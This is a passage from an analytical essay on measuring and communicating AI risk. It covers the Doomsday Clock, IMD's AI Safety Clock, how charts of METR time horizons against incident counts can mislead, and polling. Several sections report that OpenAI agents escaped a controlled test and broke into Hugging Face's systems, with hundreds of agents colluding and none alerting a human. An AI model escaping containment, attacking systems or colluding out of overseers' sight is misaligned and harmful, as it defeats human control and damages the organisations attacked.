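In 2026 the board moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight but didn't say how much each danger contributed. Nuclear risk could account for all four seconds, or AI could have added six while something else took two away. Reports of the move emphasized different dangers. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) named unregulated AI and mirror life in its headline. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) listed expiring nuclear treaties and climate change before AI. Newsday (2026) quoted Holz on a political danger, the world splitting into hostile camps.

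Publishing weights wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the dangers interact. In their Bulletin article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by flooding leaders with information during a crisis and speeding up escalation. Holz has made a similar point.

A hypothetical example shows why that makes it impossible to assign AI a share of the risk. Suppose that a nuclear crisis breaks out in 2% of years and one crisis in ten leads to war, so the yearly risk of war is 0.2%. If AI doubles the chance that a crisis leads to war, the risk rises to 0.4%. Removing AI would eliminate half of that risk and preventing the crises would eliminate all of it, so the two shares add up to 150%. AI's contribution would also shrink if diplomats prevented more crises, even if no AI system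 changed.

The board could still publish a separate verdict on AI each January, saying whether the year's events justified moving the clock forward, back or not at all. It did something similar for climate in 2016, when it weighed the Paris climate agreement against record temperatures and wrote that it found "no climate-related justification" for moving the clock. Annual verdicts on AI would give readers a simple record of how the board's view was changing.

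### Little room left before midnight

The Doomsday Clock is so close to midnight that even a clear verdict on AI could move it forward only slightly. In 1968 the magazine moved the clock from 12 minutes to midnight to seven because of wars in Vietnam, South Asia and the Middle East and new nuclear weapons in France and China. In 2023 it moved the clock from 100 seconds to 90, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. The first move was 30 times larger, but the events behind it were probably not 30 times worse. It was larger because the clock started further from midnight.

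Until 2017 the board had never moved the clock by less than a minute. That year it moved the clock only 30 seconds, explaining that Donald Trump had been president for just a few days. In 2020 it began to give the time in seconds, and its next three moves were ten seconds, one second and four seconds.

The board had the opposite problem in 1991. The original drawing showed only the last part of the hour, and 17 minutes to midnight was outside it, so the directors put the hand there anyway. They can't extend the dial past midnight, which "means there is nothing left to do", as Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's chief executive, put it in The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026). The board will have to keep making small moves, stop moving the clock, or find reasons to move it back. If AI became much more dangerous next year, the board could move the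 hand only a few seconds closer to midnight.

The readings are also hard to compare over time. One editor chose two minutes in 1953 with only nuclear weapons in mind, while 18 people chose 85 seconds in 2026 after considering at least four kinds of danger. The clock therefore does badly on measurability. An equally expert board given the same news might choose 60 seconds or five minutes, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

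### Critics and replies

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, called the clock "an exercise in pessimism and PR" in 2016. He pointed out, among other things, that countries had greatly reduced their stocks of nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to the clock as a measure of nuclear danger. The clock stood at three minutes to midnight in both 1984 and 2016, though there were far fewer warheads in 2016. According to its statements, the board also considers whether rival governments are talking and whether treaties are holding, and since 2007 it has included dangers other than nuclear weapons. These factors explain why the clock can move closer to midnight while arsenals shrink, but not why 1984 and 2016 deserved the same setting.

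Bell also describes the clock as an assessment of present conditions and a warning that people can still act, not a prediction. This answers the complaint that midnight never comes, but it also means that no event could show that 85 seconds was the wrong setting, the way events can show that a forecast was wrong.

Other critics call the clock political, and they can cite the board's own statements. In 2017 the board wrote that one person's statements had not historically influenced the setting, then listed Trump's statements and cabinet choices among its reasons for moving the clock. In 2026 it urged Congress to repudiate his "war on renewable energy". But the clock's long record doesn't show a simple party bias. Six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents, and the Bulletin credits Ronald Reagan's leadership for the treaty behind the 1988 move. The board also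 blames Russia and China for much of the present danger.

A reader who supports Trump's approach to AI will probably still see the 2026 passage on regulation as the view of an opponent. That limits the clock's credibility in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based. In the clock's favor, the Bulletin has no AI product to sell. But it depends partly on donations, and the clock is its best publicity, so it has some reason to prefer a setting that makes news, such as a record low, to an unchanged time.

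### A famous image with an untested effect

The clock's greatest strength is that it is easy to notice and understand. Anyone can see that midnight is bad and that the hands are close to it. The Clash, The Who and Iron Maiden have all recorded songs that refer to it, and it recurs throughout the graphic novel *Watchmen*. In 2026 the Bulletin won the Miwon Peace Prize in South Korea, where Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, praised the clock as a global benchmark.

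There appears to be no controlled study of whether a new setting of the clock affects what people believe, how they vote or what governments do, although the Bulletin said in 2017 that each setting "galvanizes a global debate". For a basic, inexpensive test, researchers could tell a random half of a survey sample about the January setting, then ask everyone how worried they are about nuclear war, climate change and AI, and ask again a month later. The answers would also show whether people connect the clock with AI or still think only of nuclear weapons.

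The Doomsday Clock may have only a weak effect. Many Americans became indifferent to the colour-coded terrorism alert, and people may also become indifferent to a Clock that has been at three minutes or less to midnight since 2015 and only ever moves slightly closer. However, one announcement a year is easier to notice than a colour on permanent display.

### Clocks for AI alone

IMD created a separate *AI Safety Clock* to try to avoid the problem of a single clock setting covering several threats. Its midnight is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities that acts without human oversight, could do significant harm. This is earlier than the Bulletin's midnight, because harm would be possible but might not have happened yet.

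IMD's staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through a dashboard, and add their own research and expert opinion. They look at three properties of AI systems: sophistication (how well they reason), autonomy (how far they act without people) and execution (what they can do in the physical world and in networks). They also consider laws and companies' safety policies, which can hold the clock back. Outsiders can read the reasons for a move, but they can't repeat the procedure behind it because the dashboard is proprietary.

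IMD launched its clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. By May 2025 it was at 24 minutes. In September 2025 IMD moved it four minutes, to 20, its largest single move so far (IMD, 2025). IMD moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026, and it was still there on 5 September. At its average pace from launch to March 2026, a little over seven minutes a year, the clock would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. IMD says it isn't trying to predict anything, so it will presumably have to make smaller moves, as the Bulletin did.

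To explain the clock's movement, IMD's March update cites the release of four leading models within 25 days, the spread of AI agents through office software, humanoid robots in factories, and the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to remove safeguards. Much of this concerns AI capability and adoption, so the AI Safety Clock partly repeats what a capability curve already shows. Some other material in the update, such as women's greater exposure to automation at work, has no obvious connection with uncontrolled AI.

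IMD also named signs that could move the clock again, including models that coordinate with other AI systems. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents colluded in July's attack on Hugging Face and that none tried to tell a human. That looks very much like the sign IMD described, yet the clock had not moved seven weeks later. IMD may have been waiting for its next regular review, but a clock that follows thousands of news feeds could reasonably respond faster.

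IMD promotes its clock in the mainstream press to reach a wide audience, but it is far less known than the Doomsday Clock. It has existed for two years rather than nearly eighty, and a business school doesn't have the moral authority of scientists warning about a bomb they had helped to build. The borrowed image probably hurts too, because people who see a clock near midnight think of the original. Audrey Tang's title uses "AI Doomsday Clock" as a figure of speech that readers will recognise without thinking of a particular clock.

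Anyone can make such a clock. The little-known website INHUMAIN.AI published *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), which stood at eight minutes to midnight in February 2026, based on eight kinds of risk. IMD's clock then stood at 20 minutes and the Bulletin's at 85 seconds. These readings can't be compared, because each clock defines midnight and a minute in its own way. The differences therefore don't show that AI is a small part of the world's danger, or that the people setting the clocks disagree sharply about it.

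## Drawing an indicator beside a capability curve for the public

A harm indicator and a capability curve have even less in common than two AI clocks do, but people still compare them. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of one chapter of the 2026 AI Index, lists as its first finding that responsible AI benchmarking "is not keeping up with AI advances and deployments". As evidence, it cites the shortage of published results on responsible AI benchmarks and the rise in recorded incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025.

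The shortage of published results directly supports the finding. The incident totals provide much weaker support, because they are counts rather than rates and could rise even if every developer published every safety test.

Readers who remember only the words "not keeping up" will probably apply them to responsible AI as a whole. But some of Stanford HAI's other figures point the opposite way, so whether responsible AI is keeping up depends on which series someone picks. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, and the number of AI governance jobs grew by 17%. A policy on paper may prevent very little harm, but these figures represent responsible AI at least as well as a count of news stories does.

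### One pair of numbers, several charts

The obvious way for a newspaper to chart this comparison is with two vertical axes, showing time horizon in minutes on the left and recorded incidents on the right. In METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon rose by a factor of 5.3, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Recorded incidents rose by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025.

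If the left axis runs from 0 to 400 minutes, the horizon line starts at 15% of the chart's height (60/400) and ends at 80% (320/400). To lay the incident line exactly on top of it, the designer has to put 233 incidents at 15% and 362 at 80%. The difference of 129 incidents must fill 65% of the height, so the incident axis spans 129/0.65, or about 198 incidents. It starts at 233 − 0.15 × 198, or about 203, and ends at about 402.

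A designer can make any two rising series match this way if each has only two points, so the match is not evidence of a connection. Changing the limits of the right axis makes the same data look quite different. In every row of this table, the horizon line climbs from 15% to 80% of the height.

| Right axis (incidents) | Height of the incident line | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
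| 203 to 402 | 15% to 80% | Harm rises in step with capability |
| 0 to 2,000 | 12% to 18% | Capability soars and harm hardly moves |
| 230 to 365 | 2% to 98% | Harm is outrunning capability |
| 0 to 453 | 51% to 80% | Capability has caught up with harm |

Starting both axes at zero rules out the first and third versions but not the other two, because the designer can still choose where each axis ends.

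Indexing removes that choice, but the designer still has to choose where the lines meet. If the designer sets the first value of each series to 100 and draws both on one axis, the horizon rises to 533 and incidents rise to 155, so the lines start together and diverge sharply. If the designer sets the last values to 100 instead, the horizon starts at 19 and incidents start at 64, and the lines converge. The ratios are the same in both charts, but capability seems to be pulling away from harm in the first and catching up with it in the second.

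A logarithmic scale solves this problem. Equal distances on it represent equal multiplications, so 100 is as far from 200 as 200 is from 400. The horizon rises by 2.4 doublings and incidents by 0.64, so the horizon's rise is 3.8 times as tall, compared with nearly eight times on the first indexed chart. Changing the index's base moves a line up or down without altering its slope. But the two series must share one scale, because with separate logarithmic axes the designer could stretch one until the lines coincided again.

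The public may find a logarithmic chart harder to read, because steady doubling appears on it as an unremarkable straight line. People are already bad at judging exponential growth. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which even highly educated people underestimated it, including people who knew about the bias.

Capability and harm have no common unit, whatever scale the chart uses. METR expresses capability in minutes of human work, but it could have counted doublings from one minute. Sixty minutes is 5.9 doublings and 320 minutes is 8.3, so on that measure capability rose by 41%, less than incidents did. Both measures are legitimate, so the claim that capability is growing faster than harm depends on a choice of unit that most readers would not notice.

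Thin lines also make both series look more exact than they are. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so even if the 60 minutes for Sonnet were exact, the increase could be anywhere from 2.8 to 12 times. The increase in incidents goes from 1.55 to about 1.70 times when the chart includes the entries that editors had added by the end of July 2026.

### Release dates and yearly totals

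METR also dates each horizon by the model's release, while an incident total covers a calendar year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out after 2024, so it cannot have caused any of that year's 233 incidents. Opus 4.5 was available for only the last few weeks of 2025, so it can have caused very few of that year's 362. Most of those incidents presumably involved older models, or voice and image generators that METR doesn't test.

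The periods also differ in length, since the horizon's increase took nine months and the incident totals are a year apart. At the same pace over twelve months, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 5.33^(12/9), or about 9.3. A newspaper that printed 5.3 beside 1.55 would understate the gap in growth rates, although METR's longer-run trend is slower than this pair of models implies.

A capability curve can gain a point whenever a new model appears, but the incident series gains one a year, some months late. In a copy archived in March 2026, the chart in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) still ended with 2024. Plotting it beside the latest horizons that month would have shown capability still rising after the harm line ended. The chart's title includes the word "reported", a good feature that other charts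 could copy. But the warnings about press coverage and revised totals are in the text around the chart, so a screenshot leaves them out.

### Panels and flags

A less misleading design puts the series in separate, stacked panels that share a time axis. The top panel could show METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, with a dot and error bars at each model's release date. The panel below could show each year's incidents as a bar spanning the year, since the total covers the whole year. The 2025 bar could have a dark section for the 362 incidents in Stanford HAI's report and a pale one for the 41 that editors added later. A third panel might show a rate of harm, such as the estimated share of chatbot conversations about self-harm that went badly.

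Stacked panels have no crossing lines for readers to misinterpret, but still show whether both series rose and roughly when. A designer could exaggerate a trend by making one panel taller, but the bars at least have to start at zero, because people compare their lengths. The main drawback is that stacked panels look dull, so an editor with room for one picture may well prefer to plot both series as lines on a single chart.

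Developers' declared risk levels have dates but no quantities, so the natural way to show them is as labelled flags at the right dates on the capability curve. METR's chart would have a flag for Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, one for GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating in February 2026 and one for GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in September 2026. The flags would show readers when developers themselves began to treat their models as dangerous, which the curve alone can't show.

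The flags should all be the same height and have a different colour for each developer, since the companies' scales don't match. Labels should mark ratings that were only precautions, as the first two were. METR's chart had no value later than May 2026 when this year's Critical rating arrived, so that flag would stand to the right of the last dot. The curve should end at that dot, because extending it to the flag would show a measurement that wasn't made.

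### What people respond to

Even a well-drawn chart can fail to move people. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, want a public movement for AI regulation. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the risk that AI ends humanity).

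Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person did this 15 times and so saw each message about three times. The method forces people to choose, whereas many would call everything important on an ordinary rating scale. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about children came second and scored most consistently.

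Each message was shown more than 3,000 times, so its score should be fairly precise. The theme scores are less reliable because each is based on only three sentences. One message, about a chatbot therapist who made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. People picked the theme's other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A different writer might also have written three better messages on existential risk.

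The paper's abstract also slightly overstates its result by describing existential risk as the lowest theme "across all demographics". In the detailed findings, it ranks last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A more important limit is that the scores are relative. Someone who found all 18 messages alarming and someone who found them all dull would produce the same scores if they ranked them in the same order. Later polls suggest that many people do worry about extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* that used a stricter measure, whether people saw a high risk. In that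 poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems. So the order in the message test looks about right for jobs and extinction, but last place doesn't mean people are indifferent.

A compelling message does not necessarily lead to action. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

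None of the five indicators measures jobs. The closest match to the theme of children is the estimate of how often chatbots mishandle conversations about self-harm, which covers users of all ages. A version limited to teenagers would probably hold the public's attention far better than a chart of hacking tests, although those tests give more warning of a catastrophe. Whoever publishes a chart of harm and risk will have to decide how much to base its contents on what interests the public.

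Research on climate images points to a further difficulty, since no type of picture made people feel both that climate change was important and that they could do something about it. Saffron O'Neill of the University of Exeter and her colleagues ran workshops in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which people ranked the same pictures first by how important they made climate change feel, and then by how able to act they made people feel. *Getting the Picture* (O'Neill, 2025) summarises the results, which were much the same in all three countries. Pictures of climate impacts made the issue feel important but made people feel less able to act. Pictures of future energy made people feel most able to act, and pictures of politicians and celebrities made the issue seem less important.

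These were photographs, and people may respond differently to a line on a chart. Still, a chart of rising AI danger is more like a picture of a flood than one of a wind farm. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about one poll, brought up the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If O'Neill's finding carries over, publishers should include practical advice beside the chart, such as how to report an incident or what to ask a child's school, rather than expect readers to infer it from the curve.

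### The break-in at Hugging Face

Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several years of open letters, expert statements and an international summit. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Search data are volatile, as the researchers concede, but they suggest that one death reached people whom the experts' warnings had not. Single events may always attract more public attention than a charted indicator, however well someone draws it.

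The biggest such event of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Neither company knew at first what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. People can follow this story without a chart because it has a culprit, a victim and an escape. But no member of the public was hurt, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

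By September, reports on public opinion were treating the break-in as background. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gave it one sentence and said more about an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over the risk of extinction. Quinnipiac University introduced its poll with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its results as a response to that week's warnings. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. There seems to be no figure for how many had heard of the break-in.

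Two pollsters have each asked the same question about AI more than once. Quinnipiac University asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) gives the March result and the one from a year earlier. Reuters and Ipsos asked voters in August 2025 and October 2026 whether AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

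| Question | Before the break-in | After the break-in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% in 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | Newsmax; Quinnipiac University |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | Roughly 62% in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 | CNA |
| The US should not use AI to choose military targets | 49% in August 2025 | 57% in October 2026 | CNA |

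Opinion about AI's effect on daily life had shifted eleven points against AI before the break-in and did not change afterward. That question is a poor test of the break-in's effect, since an attack on a technology company doesn't affect most people's daily lives. The question about losing control is much closer to what happened in July, and the answers to it hardly changed in 14 months. The only clear change in the table is on military targeting, which has no obvious link to the Hugging Face break-in.

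Reuters and Ipsos also ask whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share who thought so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. Both polls came after the break-in. With samples of about 1,300 people, a difference of less than four points could easily be due to chance.

Other surveys show that public opinion of AI was already worsening. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reported in June that half of Americans feared someone in their household could eventually lose a job to AI. At the end of July, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. This appeared so soon after the attack that most of the interviews probably took place before it. Worries about jobs seem a likelier cause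 than rogue agents. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

Hacking ranked above every other risk in the ABC News and *Washington Post* poll, perhaps because of the break-in, but there is no earlier reading from that poll for comparison. Quinnipiac University found that, even after an attack by autonomous agents, 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about agents acting by themselves.

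The attack may have had more effect on people inside the industry, whose warnings then reached the public. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in September the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) dates from the week after those calls. But the companies had other reasons to speak up by then, including the abilities of their newest models, so how much the attack changed their minds is a guess.

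### From alarm to policy

The political response in Washington was modest. At the end of September, six companies signed voluntary safety principles at the White House, but CNA notes that these included no stated consequences for a company that breaks them. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. In early October, Congress had still not agreed on a law, although 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation.

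Wide support of this kind puts little pressure on politicians if voters care more about other things. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top concerns just before November's congressional elections. Opinion on the gravest risk, that AI could end humanity, has also split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows concern among liberals rising from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Liberals are now a more receptive audience than conservatives for a chart that warns of catastrophe, which wasn't true three years ago. The Los Angeles Times reports that majorities in both parties still support protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

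Data centre construction was the AI issue that did reach many election campaigns. CNA reports that 56% of voters wanted limits on it and that candidates from both parties called for a pause. People can see and hear a data centre near their home, and they blame it for their electricity bills. Capability curves, incident counts and the attack on Hugging Face lack this direct connection to people's daily lives.

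A regularly updated chart can still keep an event like the break-in in view after news coverage fades. The break-in could appear in every update as one more flag on the time axis, at July 2026. The publisher would need a written rule for which events get a flag, such as every incident above a stated level of severity. Otherwise the flags would depend on what the publisher wanted people to worry about, and critics could fairly call them propaganda.
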